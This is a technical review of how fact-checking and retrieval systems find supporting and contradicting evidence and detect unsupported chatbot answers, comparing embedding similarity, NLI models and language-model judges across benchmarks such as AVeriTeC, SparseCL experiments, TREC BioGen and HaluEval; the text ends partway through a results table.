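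The rules performed poorly on the development set, even though the team had tuned the thresholds on that set. The system answered "not enough evidence" eight times and was right once. It answered "conflicting evidence" 26 times and was right twice. Conflicting cases make up 38 of the 500 claims, so choosing 26 claims at random would also have found about two. One would expect this if supporting and refuting passages have similar cosines, because the variance would then mostly reflect how far the ten passages differ in topic and wording, and only slightly whether their assertions conflict.

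Removing both rules raised the overall score from 0.296 to 0.318 and barely changed the time per claim, which went from 4.68 to 4.83 seconds. The entry was the fastest in the competition because of other changes, such as searching groups of four sentences instead of single ones. When Upravitelev and colleagues let the language model choose among all four labels, it recognised conflicting evidence much better than the rules did, with an F1 of 0.28 against 0.06. However, it also overused the rare labels, and F1 on refuted claims fell from 0.81 to 0.52.

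### What the verdicts rest on

A classifier can score well on verdicts without using its evidence. It may have learned which kinds of claim tend to be false, or a language model may have memorized the claim from its training data. Writers who produce false claims by altering true sentences, as FEVER's did, could also leave patterns of wording that a classifier learns. The simplest check is to remove the evidence and measure how far the score falls. Qazi and colleagues don't report that test, so it is unclear how much of DeReC's success depends on the retrieved sentences.

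The original AVeriTeC paper also tests a model without evidence. It scored 0.17 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, while the same kind of model scored 0.49 with the annotators' evidence. But 62% of the test claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 0.19. Because the model without evidence scored even lower, it is a poor guide to how well verdicts can be predicted from the claims alone, and the gap between the two models may overstate how much the evidence helps.

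GPT-3.5 is a more informative comparison. It scored 0.39 without a search engine. The baseline with its own retrieved evidence averaged 0.34 across the four labels, although the paper gives the average as 0.23. GPT-3.5 evidently had useful knowledge of the claims or their subjects, and better retrieval cannot explain that part of its score.

Memory could also affect the later competitions. Akhtar and colleagues note that Qwen3, the most widely used model in 2025, probably had training data up to March of that year, while the test claims date from 2024. Cao and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by splitting the AVerImaTeC claims at January 2025, the training cutoff of the model that the winner used. The winner scored 53% on the 330 older claims and 73% on the 22 newer ones, although it should have done worse on the newer claims if it had relied on memory. Most other teams also scored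 higher on the newer claims. The organisers suspect that evidence about recent events is easier to find. The comparison makes heavy reliance on memory less likely but can't rule it out, because it includes only 22 newer claims.

A more direct check is to show people the evidence that a system retrieved and ask what verdict it justifies, as both AVeriTeC competitions did with human raters. In 2025, the system's verdict matched the raters' 80% of the time when they judged that the evidence supported the claim, and 77% of the time when they judged that it refuted the claim. When they judged that there was not enough evidence, the verdicts matched only 24% of the time. In 70% of those cases the system had answered "supported" or "refuted", compared with 72% in 2024. Some teams had stopped their systems from using the rarer labels, because language models chose them too often and most claims in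 the test are refuted. The scoring thus rewarded systems for giving a firm verdict on evidence that the raters considered insufficient.

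## Finding evidence that contradicts a claim

A fact-checker needs evidence against a claim as much as evidence for it. If an embedding model places a claim and its denial close together, a search for the claim will find the denial, but the similarity score won't show that it is a denial. Most of the models in the earlier sections have this problem. If training pushes the two apart, the score separates them, but the denial is no longer among the claim's nearest neighbours, so the search misses it. Missing the denial is arguably worse, because a later component can sort supporting passages from refuting ones only if the search has returned both.

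### Models that push contradictions away

*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well search methods find an existing fact-check of a claim. People edit claims as they share them, and some people deny them. The same fact-check applies to "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu", because the evidence that settles one settles the other. The researchers used GPT-4o to write negated versions of tweets, then tested whether twelve search methods could find the matching entry among 14,231 claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The entries were short statements of the claims themselves, so the correct match for a negated tweet usually contradicted it.

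The measure was mean average precision over the top 20 results, which is high when the right entry is near the top. Negation lowered the score of the embedding model sentence-t5-large by 27.2 points and that of its smaller version by 21.4. The scores of BM25 and the widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 hardly changed, and that of NV-Embed-v2, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, fell by 0.5. Magomere and colleagues suggest that the Sentence-T5 models did badly because they were trained mainly on NLI data, with contradictions as negative examples. They didn't test this by comparing the same model with and without that training, but the pattern is what such training should produce.

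The models may also have learned to avoid negation words more than contradictory meanings. Magomere and colleagues also tested double negatives, which restore the original meaning by putting "It is not true that" in front of the negated claim. Sentence-t5-large still lost 14.7 points on these, while no model outside the Sentence-T5 family lost more than 5.

Reranking the top 50 results narrowed the gap between original and negated claims from 27.2 points to 18.5. The reranker probably caused some of the remaining gap, since it increased NV-Embed-v2's loss on negated claims from 0.5 points to 7.6. Training on the task helped more. On a second collection of full fact-check articles, sentence-t5-large lost 16.7 points, and a version fine-tuned on pairs of tweets and fact-checks lost 7.2.

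Refuting evidence can also be far from a claim because it uses different words. *REVEAL* (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) describes a "semantic gap" between the neutral phrasing of claims and the vocabulary of the articles that debunk them. For instance, a post might caption a photograph as a flooded airport, while the page refuting it mentions digital manipulation and a hoax. The REVEAL system searches repeatedly, using both shared words and embeddings, and specifically targets refuting evidence. On the image-text claims of AVerImaTeC, it beat the official baseline on every measure, but its evidence recall was only 27.7% and its verdict accuracy 23.6%. Those figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from vocabulary.

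### SparseCL: a second score for contradiction

One response to the dilemma is to leave contradictions close to the claim and add a second score to detect them. *SPARSECL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from an idealised embedding in which each coordinate stands for one identifiable aspect of meaning. A claim and its contradiction would then agree on most coordinates and differ sharply on a few, while a claim and its paraphrase would differ slightly on many. Real embeddings don't have this structure, so SparseCL trains a model to produce it.

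The method measures how concentrated a difference is with the Hoyer sparsity. For two embeddings $h_1$ and $h_2$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\text{Hoyer}(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\sqrt d-\dfrac{\|h_1-h_2\|_1}{\|h_1-h_2\|_2}}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The term $\|h_1-h_2\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences, and $\|h_1-h_2\|_2$ is the ordinary distance between the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors differ in a single coordinate and 0 if they differ by the same amount in all of them.

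Take an invented example with four coordinates:

- claim: $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$
- contradiction: $(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$
- paraphrase: $(1,\,0,\,0,\,0)$

The contradiction and the paraphrase both have a cosine of 0.5 with the claim, so cosine similarity doesn't distinguish them. The contradiction differs from the claim by 1 in the first coordinate and matches it in the others. Its sum of absolute differences and its distance are both 1, so its Hoyer sparsity is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. The paraphrase differs by 0.5 in every coordinate, which gives a sum of 2, a distance of 1 and a sparsity of (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0.

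The final score adds the two measures:

$$F(p_1,p_2)=\cos\big(E(p_1),E(p_2)\big)+\alpha\cdot\text{Hoyer}\big(E_s(p_1),E_s(p_2)\big)$$

$E$ is an ordinary embedding model, $E_s$ is the specially trained one, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the engineer tunes. With $\alpha=1$ and the same vectors in both models, the contradiction scores 1.5 and the paraphrase 0.5. The cosine is still necessary because the Hoyer sparsity doesn't depend on the size of a difference, so it can't keep the search on topic by itself.

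Training treats the contradiction as the match and the paraphrase as the hard negative, reversing the usual roles of NLI data, and uses Hoyer sparsity instead of cosine similarity in the loss. Before training, the BGE embedding model gave contradictions, paraphrases and random pairs the same median sparsity, about 0.21. After training, the medians were 0.63 for contradictions, 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.21 for random pairs.

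Hoyer sparsity is also not subject to the triangle argument, which rules out using a very high cosine to mean contradiction. In an example adapted from Xu and colleagues, A is the 102-dimensional vector $(1,0,0,\dots,0)$, B is the same except for 0.001 in each of the last 100 coordinates, and C is $(0,1,0,\dots,0)$. The differences $A-C$ and $B-C$ both have a sparsity of 0.95, but $A-B$ has a sparsity of only 0.01. Two paraphrases can therefore both contradict a third text without appearing to contradict each other.

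In practice, SparseCL reranks the results of a cosine search. It fetches the nearest candidates, for example 1,000, and calculates the combined score only for those. Scoring them takes less than 1/200 of the time a cross-encoder would need, but reranking can't recover a refutation whose wording kept it out of the initial results.

### Written to contradict, or written to persuade

Xu and colleagues tested SparseCL on two collections of contradictions that GPT-4 wrote and on ArguAna, which pairs 6,753 arguments from a debating website with counter-arguments. The measure, NDCG@10, gives more credit to right answers higher in the top ten and divides the total by the best possible. These are the results when BGE supplies the cosine without further training:

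| Collection | Source of the contradictions | Cosine alone | With SparseCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | GPT-4 | 0.600 | 0.909 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 0.595 | 0.967 |
| ArguAna | Human debaters | 0.658 | 0.704 |

The gain is about seven times as large on the generated contradictions as on the human ones, and much of that difference comes from the other texts in the collections. For each original passage, GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions. Each paraphrase served as a query, and the three contradictions were the right answers. A search that ranks the other two paraphrases first and the three contradictions next has an NDCG@10 of 0.62, or 0.55 if the query itself also appears at the top. The cosine scores of 0.600 and 0.595 fall between these values, and other untrained models scored almost the same. So plain cosine probably found nearly all the contradictions and ranked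 them just below the paraphrases, with SparseCL mainly reordering a few texts at the top.

Training BGE to give contradictory texts high cosine similarity lowered its scores to 0.564 and 0.562. This kind of problem is expected from the triangle argument, because a paraphrase of the query contradicts the same texts as the query.

The original ArguAna collection contains no paraphrases of the arguments, and the best counter-argument is often the most similar text. To make the comparison fairer, Xu and colleagues added GPT-4 paraphrases. With two versions of each argument in the collection, cosine similarity alone scored 0.355 and SparseCL scored 0.679. The small gain in the table therefore understates SparseCL's advantage.

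Even so, SparseCL's 0.679 on ArguAna is far below the 0.909 and 0.967 it scored on contradictions written by GPT-4. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since ArguAna accepts only one counter-argument per query and other arguments from the opposing side may be just as good. GPT-4's contradictions also follow the original text point by point. For example, it contradicted a description of ice hockey by reversing nearly every detail, so that the sport became "a non-contact team sport played on grass" in which players kick a leather ball. A debater usually responds with a new consideration instead, and there is no particular reason for a new consideration to change only a few coordinates of the embedding. SparseCL was also trained on contradictions that GPT-4 wrote from the same prompt as those in the tests, which gave it an advantage there.

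The tuned weights fit this explanation. For BGE, the best $\alpha$ was 2.19 on MS MARCO and 4.82 on HotpotQA but only 0.18 on ArguAna, where the score depended mostly on cosine similarity. To choose the weight, an engineer would need labelled examples of the right kind of contradiction, but a fact-checking system receives many kinds.

Evidence can contradict a claim without containing a sentence worded like it. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark that includes tasks asking for contradicting documents, gives the example of a racing car whose wheelbase is shorter than a rulebook allows. The search has to find the rule that the design breaks, and recognising the violation requires comparing the car's wheelbase with the minimum in the rule.

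Xu and colleagues also used SparseCL to clean a collection that they had filled with false passages. In HotpotQA, the false passages made 44% of their possible appearances in the top ten results before cleaning and 2% afterwards, and cleaning restored most of the lost retrieval accuracy. But the procedure started with a paraphrase known to be true for each original passage and removed exactly three texts per passage, the number the researchers had planted. Hoyer sparsity gives the same score whichever text comes first, so it can flag two texts that disagree but does not show which one is wrong.

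### Telling the retriever which side to find

A retriever that accepts instructions could avoid the dilemma, since the query can include a request for opposing arguments. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested three embedding models on requests to find arguments that support or attack a claim.

Without further training, asking for one side had little effect on what the models retrieved. On held-out arguments, 39.7% of the results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three, addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. If a claim had equal numbers of arguments on each side, a model unaffected by the instruction would return the wrong side about half the time. When Sparacino and colleagues deleted the word that specified the side, such as "attacking", similarity to wrong-side arguments rose by only 0.036 on average.

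They then trained the models with wrong-side arguments as the negative examples. Qwen's rate of wrong-side results fell to 2%, but more of its results were about the wrong claim. On a validation set written by GPT-5, the share of results that took the requested side on a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen and from 7.5% to 22.6% for Instructor-XL, an older model. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse". The right and wrong answers in the training examples always shared a topic, so nothing in the training required the models to keep representing it.

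Adding negatives about other claims should train the model to stay on topic again. In this mixture, half of the remaining wrong-side examples were arguments that Gemini 3.5 Flash had rewritten to take the opposite side in similar words. On a separate test set, training on the mixture cut Qwen's off-topic results from 11.7% to 7.8%, and the model kept most of its sensitivity to the requested side. Smaller models stayed on topic more often but became less sensitive to the requested side. Instructor-XL's off-topic rate halved to 5.1%, but its wrong-side rate rose from 17.5% back up to 31.4%.

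An ordinary reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, lowered the untrained model's wrong-side rate only from 39.7% to 38.5%. It raised the trained model's rate from 2% to 35.3%, undoing most of the benefit of training. Rerankers did much better on NevIR, but there the negation was part of the question. In this test, the reranker had to follow a request for one side of a dispute, and arguments on both sides are relevant to the claim in the usual sense.

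### Looking for contradictions in PubMed

The largest public test of this kind is the BioGen track of TREC 2025, part of a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST, the US standards institute. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with 194 sentences from answers to 40 medical questions. For each sentence, a system had to search 26.8 million PubMed abstracts and return up to three new papers that supported it and up to three that contradicted it. The rules described the contradicting papers as more important.

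Llama 3.3, a language model, graded all 23 runs, including the organisers' baseline. For contradictions, the best F1 was 15.67 and the median was 3.76. For support, the best was 67.74 and the median was 48.80, and 11 runs scored above 50.

Human assessors examined 244 abstracts for ten of the questions, covering one run from each team and the baseline. The baseline did best on contradictions, with a precision of 8.33% and a recall of 10%. Three of the eight runs found no valid contradiction. One team's paper gives the number as four, but its results show three. With only ten questions, these differences are based on very few abstracts. A system would get a recall of 10% by succeeding on every sentence for one question and failing on all the others.

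The low scores may partly reflect sentences that have no contradicting paper to find, rather than bad searching. One such sentence may be the statement that cannabidiol is a non-psychoactive chemical found in cannabis. The automatic scores appear to count these sentences as failures. In one run, precision, recall and F1 for contradictions were all 0.52%, or about 1/194. That would follow if the run succeeded on one of 194 sentences and the scoring gave zero for the rest. If only a quarter of the sentences had a contradicting paper, a perfect system would score 25, and 15.67 would look fairly good. Nobody knows the true share, so the scores are better for comparing systems than for judging how close they are to the best possible score.

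Some teams tried to turn the search for contradictions into a search for support. NIST's *Runs* describes two runs from the SIB text-mining group that split each claim into smaller claims and negated each one. They then searched for the negations and asked a 7-billion-parameter language model to pick papers that confirmed them. Their contradiction F1 scores were 2.15 and 2.23, lower than the 4.21 of a simpler SIB run that used BM25 and an NLI model. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), a team from Dalhousie University also wrote separate supportive and contradictory queries, and its two runs scored 1.20 and 0.34. The idea is sensible, but a search that barely responds to "not" will return much the same papers for a claim and its negation. The small models that made the final choice may also have been at fault.

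### Does dense retrieval collapse on negation?

In the automatic grading, a team from the medical technology company GE HealthCare ranked second among the teams on contradictions, with an F1 of 8.57. Its system searched for supporting and contradicting evidence separately. For support, it took the top 100 BM25 results and reranked them by relevance. For contradictions, it took the top 1,000 results, kept sentences with phrases such as "no effect" or "did not", and used an NLI model to classify each one.

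In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) say they chose BM25 because dense retrieval loses the signal of negation, a problem they call "semantic collapse". Their evidence comes from 188 SciFact claims, 124 with supporting abstracts and 64 with contradicting ones. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks.

| Variant | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, no negation filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
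| BM25 and embeddings, no negation filter | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, 25 negated queries, new scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The claim of a collapse rests on the score of 0.023. But that variant changed several things at once, including the queries, the filter and the way it ranked candidates. Its formula for a document $d$ was

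$$S(d)=P(\text{Con}\mid d)-0.5\,P(\text{Ent}\mid d)+\text{CueBonus}$$

The first two terms are the NLI model's probabilities of contradiction and entailment, each averaged over both directions (document to claim and claim to document). The bonus is a small reward for negation words.

In one example from the paper, the claim was that expression of the protein ALDH1 is associated with better breast cancer outcomes, but the abstract reported a correlation with poor prognosis. The NLI model gave contradiction a probability of 0.99 when reading from document to claim, but wrongly gave entailment a probability of 1.00 in the other direction. Averaging the two directions gave about 0.50 for both contradiction and entailment, and the final score was 0.50 − 0.25 + 0.017 = 0.267. The first direction alone would have given about 1.00. The search had found the right abstract, but the scoring formula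 lowered its score. Sahoo and colleagues blame poor calibration in their conclusion, but in their paper's abstract they blame the vectors.

The last two rows are a much better comparison because both variants use the negation filter and fetch 1,000 candidates for contradictions. Dense retrieval scored 0.766 and BM25 scored 0.750, a difference of one claim out of 64, so the two are effectively tied. Without the filter, adding embeddings to BM25 coincided with a higher contradiction score, 0.385 against 0.109. Dense retrieval does not appear to collapse in any of these results.

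This isn't strong evidence for dense retrieval either. The collection had only 5,183 abstracts, so a search that fetches 1,000 returns almost a fifth of them, and the choice of search method can make little difference. The later steps mattered far more. With the BM25 search unchanged, classifying single sentences instead of whole abstracts raised the contradiction score from 0.156 to 0.750.

Lunardi, Zamolo and colleagues, in *TREC BioGen 2025*, provide a test on the full PubMed collection. The team, from the University of Udine, ran the same pipeline with BM25 and with a dense retriever, passing the top 50 documents to an NLI model each time. Gupta and colleagues list the scores:

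| First search | Support precision | Support recall | Contradiction precision | Contradiction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.9% | 41.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Dense | 26.6% | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

Dense retrieval was clearly worse for support but better for contradictions, the opposite of what a collapse would lead us to expect. The advantage in recall is only about 13 of the 194 sentences, and the language model that graded the runs may account for some of it. Still, the result fits what Abrishamchian and colleagues found with CoverageBench-Negate, where BM25 usually ranked an original document above its contradicting twin and the dense retrievers showed little preference. A dense retriever that can't distinguish a document from its contradiction won't systematically rank the contradiction lower.

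## Similarity scores used as the test of support

In most of the systems described so far, a similarity score selects the evidence and another component determines what it shows. Some systems leave out the second component. A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents can still misstate them, so engineers often add a groundedness check, a test of whether the sources support the answer. The kind that requires the least computation embeds the answer and the sources and flags the answer as a hallucination, meaning an unsupported statement, if the vectors are too far apart. These checks detect crude errors well, but on subtle ones they perform little better than chance. Checks that process the two texts together are more accurate, though the best of them still misclassify about one claim in five on the main benchmark.

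### One wrong date, three checks

Suppose a chatbot retrieves the sentence "The Ashmere reservoir, which opened in 1931, supplies 40,000 homes" and answers, "The Ashmere reservoir opened in 1913."

An embedding check subtracts the cosine similarity between an answer and its source from 1 and treats the result as a risk score. An answer that gives the wrong date but repeats most of the source's wording might have a cosine of 0.95 and a risk of 0.05. A correct but terse answer, "It dates from 1931", might have a cosine of 0.70 and a risk of 0.30. These numbers are invented, but the tests with minimal pairs give strong reason to expect the wrong answer to receive the lower risk score. A threshold low enough to flag the wrong answer would also flag the correct one.

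A natural language inference (NLI) check takes the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. If the source says the reservoir opened in 1931 and the answer says 1913, both can't be true, so a good NLI model gives entailment a low probability and the check flags the answer. The check is less reliable if the answer is only "1913", because NLI models train mostly on full sentences. It may also be less reliable if the source gives the date indirectly, for example as four years after work began in 1927.

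A language-model judge reads both texts in one prompt and answers a question such as whether the response is faithful to the document. It can compare the two dates and do any arithmetic needed. It usually costs more, and it can miss one wrong date in a long summary.

A check's detection rate is the share of unsupported answers it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of faithful answers it flags. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both together, so neither rate means much without the other.

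### Setting a threshold that catches 95% of errors

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, fixed the detection rate at about 95% and measured how many faithful answers a check would then flag. The risk score was the average of three parts:

- one minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest source document
- one minus the entailment probability, from an NLI model, of the answer's least supported sentence
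- the share of the answer's content words with no close match in the sources

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a known error rate. It has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ answers known to be hallucinated and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of hallucinations that the check may miss, and use the score at position $\lceil (n+1)\alpha\rceil$ as the threshold.
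4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

With 599 examples and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the threshold is the 30th lowest score. If a new hallucination comes from the same population as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 600 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest 30, so the check catches 95% of hallucinations on average. (Strictly, the formula should round down instead of up when $(n+1)\alpha$ is not a whole number, but with 600 examples this changes the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.) The guarantee does not cover faithful answers, so a check that flagged every answer would also satisfy it.

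| Dataset | Where the errors come from | Errors caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies that GPT-3 wrote from memory | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Responses of six language models to supplied documents | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, asked to write wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% |

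The swapped answers were easy to detect. Their scores averaged 0.49, compared with 0.11 for faithful answers, and the two groups didn't overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for wrong answers and 0.30 for faithful ones. To catch 95% of the errors there, the threshold had to drop to 0.06, which is below the scores of almost all answers, wrong or faithful.

The embedding part of the score did just as badly on HaluEval when Sinha tested it alone, and so did a newer embedding model from OpenAI. A reranker flagged 99% of the faithful answers, although rerankers handle negation much better than embeddings.

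### What the rates mean

The baseline for the false-positive rates in the table is 95%, because a check that flagged 95% of all answers at random would catch 95% of the errors and also flag 95% of the faithful answers. The 88% on RAGTruth is slightly better than guessing, but it is based on only 65 faithful answers, and its confidence interval runs from 77% to 94.5%. On HaluEval, the similarity score did slightly worse than guessing. The 50% on WikiBio is a real improvement on guessing, but about 92% of the passages contain hallucinations, so the rate can be based on only about 20 faithful ones.

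Sinha contrasts the 100% on HaluEval with the 7% of faithful answers flagged by a language-model judge. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that the abstract calls GPT-4, and it caught only 67% of the errors. When the threshold was set so that the combined similarity score also caught 67% of the errors, the score still flagged about 78% of faithful answers. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the rate stays above 90% at every threshold. The gap between 7% and 78% is still very large, and it is the best evidence in the paper.

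The judge's false-positive rate at 95% detection is unknown because it gave one-word verdicts, which left no threshold to adjust. One could raise its detection rate by also flagging a random share of the answers it passes. Since it misses 33% of the errors, reaching 95% would require flagging about 85% of those answers, which would raise its false-positive rate from 7% to about 86%. A judge that gave probabilities would presumably do better, but comparing 7% with 100% still compares a lenient check with a very strict one.

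The NLI results are also better than Sinha's account suggests. The NLI part of the combined score flagged every faithful answer. A second version, which combined two NLI models, caught 93% of the errors and flagged 57% of the faithful answers. That is too many false alarms for any product, but flagging answers at random would flag about 93% of the faithful ones to catch the same share of errors.

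Hallucinated text scores higher than faithful text on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302), so Sinha is wrong that the direction of the score reverses on WikiBio. The gap is just wider there. Sinha's theory is that WikiBio is easier because GPT-3 made crude errors, whereas later models make plausible ones, so detection gets harder as models improve. The RAGTruth results don't support this, since the false-positive rate was 89% for answers from OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama 2 and 88% for Mistral.

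Sinha is the paper's only author, and a co-author might have caught some of its inconsistencies. The models that wrote the answers all date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current models.

### Errors written to order

The wrong answers in *HaluEval*'s question-answering set are artificial, as the swapped answers are, although Sinha presents the difference between them as one between real and synthetic hallucinations. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a passage and the right answer, and asked it for a plausible wrong one. In the example they supplied, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the wrong one is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT produced two wrong answers for each question, then chose the one that seemed more plausible and closer to the truth. The HaluEval errors were therefore selected to be hard, while the swapped answers happen to be easy. RAGTruth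 is better evidence about ordinary use because its errors occurred when models were asked for proper answers.

Correct answers in HaluEval can also be identified without checking any facts. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that picking the shorter answer identifies the correct one 95.9% of the time. People wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two also differ in style. A classifier that only counted the words in each answer, without seeing the source, separated them with an area under the curve of 0.966. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers were also longer in other datasets, where length alone often worked as well as sophisticated detectors.

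Answer length might explain why the similarity score did worse than guessing. Many correct answers in HaluEval are bare names, such as "Conservative" for a politician's party. A full sentence containing the wrong name probably resembles a paragraph more than a bare name does, so the correct answer gets the higher risk score. GPT-4o-mini may have benefited from the same difference, because the wrong answers read more like a chatbot's. The 100% and 7% results could be specific to this dataset.

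### Changing only the method of comparison

An older experiment isolates the comparison method better. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed a check that needs no sources. It asks the model the same question 20 more times and flags any sentence that the other answers don't back up. Manakul and colleagues tested it on 238 biographies by GPT-3, the same collection that Sinha later used under the name WikiBio. Annotators had labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which turned the method into a groundedness check.

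The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for finding sentences with errors. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores 73.

| Method of comparison | Against 20 other answers | Against the Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 91.2 |
| Language-model judge | 93.4 | 93.6 |

When sentences were checked against the real article, embedding similarity covered about 31% of the distance from a random ranking to a perfect one, compared with 67% for NLI and 76% for the judge. The embedding measure, BERTScore, compares the embeddings of individual words, so a method that uses a single vector per sentence might do better or worse. All three methods were tested on the same sentences, labels and source, and NLI scored much closer to the judge than to the embeddings. The total failure of the single NLI score on HaluEval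 is therefore weak evidence about NLI in general.

A related method, semantic entropy, comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). It also samples several answers to one question, then groups those that mean the same thing and measures how evenly they spread over the groups:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

In the simplest version, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If seven of ten answers date the reservoir to 1931 and three to 1913, $H$ is 0.61 and the user has some warning. If the grouping step treats the two dates as equivalent, all ten answers fall into one group and $H$ is 0, as if the model were certain. If all ten answers give the same date but the grouping step puts each in its own group because their wording differs, $H$ is 2.3, the highest possible value for ten answers.

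The original method puts two answers in the same group only if an NLI model labels each as entailing the other. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) points out that this separates correct answers when one adds a true detail, such as naming humans and dogs as examples of mammals. It proposes averaging the cosine similarities between the answers' embeddings instead.

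McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested several ways of grouping short answers against a person's grouping. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, NLI matched the person's grouping on 85% of pairs and a language model on 84%. Embeddings matched it on 82% with a cosine cutoff of 0.95, but on only 66% with a cutoff of 0.85. Short answers are an easy case for embeddings because a name makes up much of the text, but even here the cutoff has to be well chosen. Researchers are still proposing both approaches. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (November 2026) drops NLI and groups answers by their positions in embedding space.

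### An embedding trained on wrong answers

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that off-the-shelf embedding and NLI comparisons are both at fault. They measured the errors on sets of 1,000 pairs. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, an ordinary embedding model still gave the two versions an average cosine of 0.91. NLI models made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. The average was 0.27 for a full sentence and a bare name, which may help explain why NLI had trouble with HaluEval's short answers.

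They then trained an embedding model on sets of three answers to the same question, two correct and one wrong. The model reads the question with each answer. Training pushes the embeddings of the two correct answers closer together than those of a correct and a wrong answer, by a fixed margin. The wrong answer shares the correct answers' topic and often their sentence structure, so the model has to use the fact itself to tell them apart.

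Hoche and colleagues put the new model into seven existing uncertainty methods, changing nothing else, and tested them on 18 combinations of a model and a dataset. Accuracy improved in 120 of 126 cases. For the best method, the chance that a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one rose from 0.68 with ordinary embeddings to 0.76. The best NLI-based method also scored 0.68, and guessing gives 0.50. Comparing the answers to one question took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with the new model and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds with NLI.

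Most of the gain came from the choice of wrong answers used as negative examples. The untrained model scored 0.679. Training with no negative examples lowered the score to 0.650, while using answers to other questions as negatives raised it to 0.705 and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. The training formula for embeddings would predict this effect.

The model only compares answers with each other, so its results don't show that it can test whether a source supports an answer. It gave a similarity of 0.98 to two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France. That score suits the model's purpose because the sentences agree, but it also means that a chatbot that makes the same mistake every time will appear confident. A groundedness check would need a similar model trained on passages and unsupported answers.

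Kersting and colleagues use embeddings to test answers against a collection of texts. They measure how much the change from one sentence's vector to the next differs from the usual changes at that point in the collection. In their test, a small language model answered questions about US regulations without seeing the regulations, and a larger model judged the answers. The average difference was 1.23 for supported answers and 1.58 for contradicted ones. The gap is in the right direction, but averages don't show how many answers a threshold would misclassify. The method also labels scores between two thresholds "unsure", so the system can send doubtful answers to a slower check.

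### Trained checkers and current judges

LLM-AggreFact is the main benchmark for checks that read the claim and the source together. It combines 11 datasets of human-labeled claims, including RAGTruth. The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. *HalluGuard* (October 2025) listed the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B at 77.6%. By November 2026, the best published score on the leaderboard was 79.45%, for a 27-billion-parameter model trained to answer yes-or-no questions with a probability.

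In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a score of 79.51%, give or take about one point, for a product that combines three commercial models. One of the three, a general-purpose frontier model, did about as well alone on a sample of the claims. Some developers have aimed for much smaller checkers, such as the one-billion-parameter *ThinknCheck* (2026), which was trained on written rationales.

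In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested the alternatives on 495 of the benchmark's claims. They used GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, and Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. The instructions told both models to reject claims with a wrong time or number. Averaged over the 11 datasets, balanced accuracy was 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.3% for Jev, a statistical tie.

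The two models' false-positive rates can be calculated from the counts in the paper. The table also includes two results from Hobbs and Hinson, measured only on RAGTruth. Reader A in those results is one of the cheaper models inside GauntletScore.

| Check | Claims | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 495 from 11 datasets | 77% | 18% |
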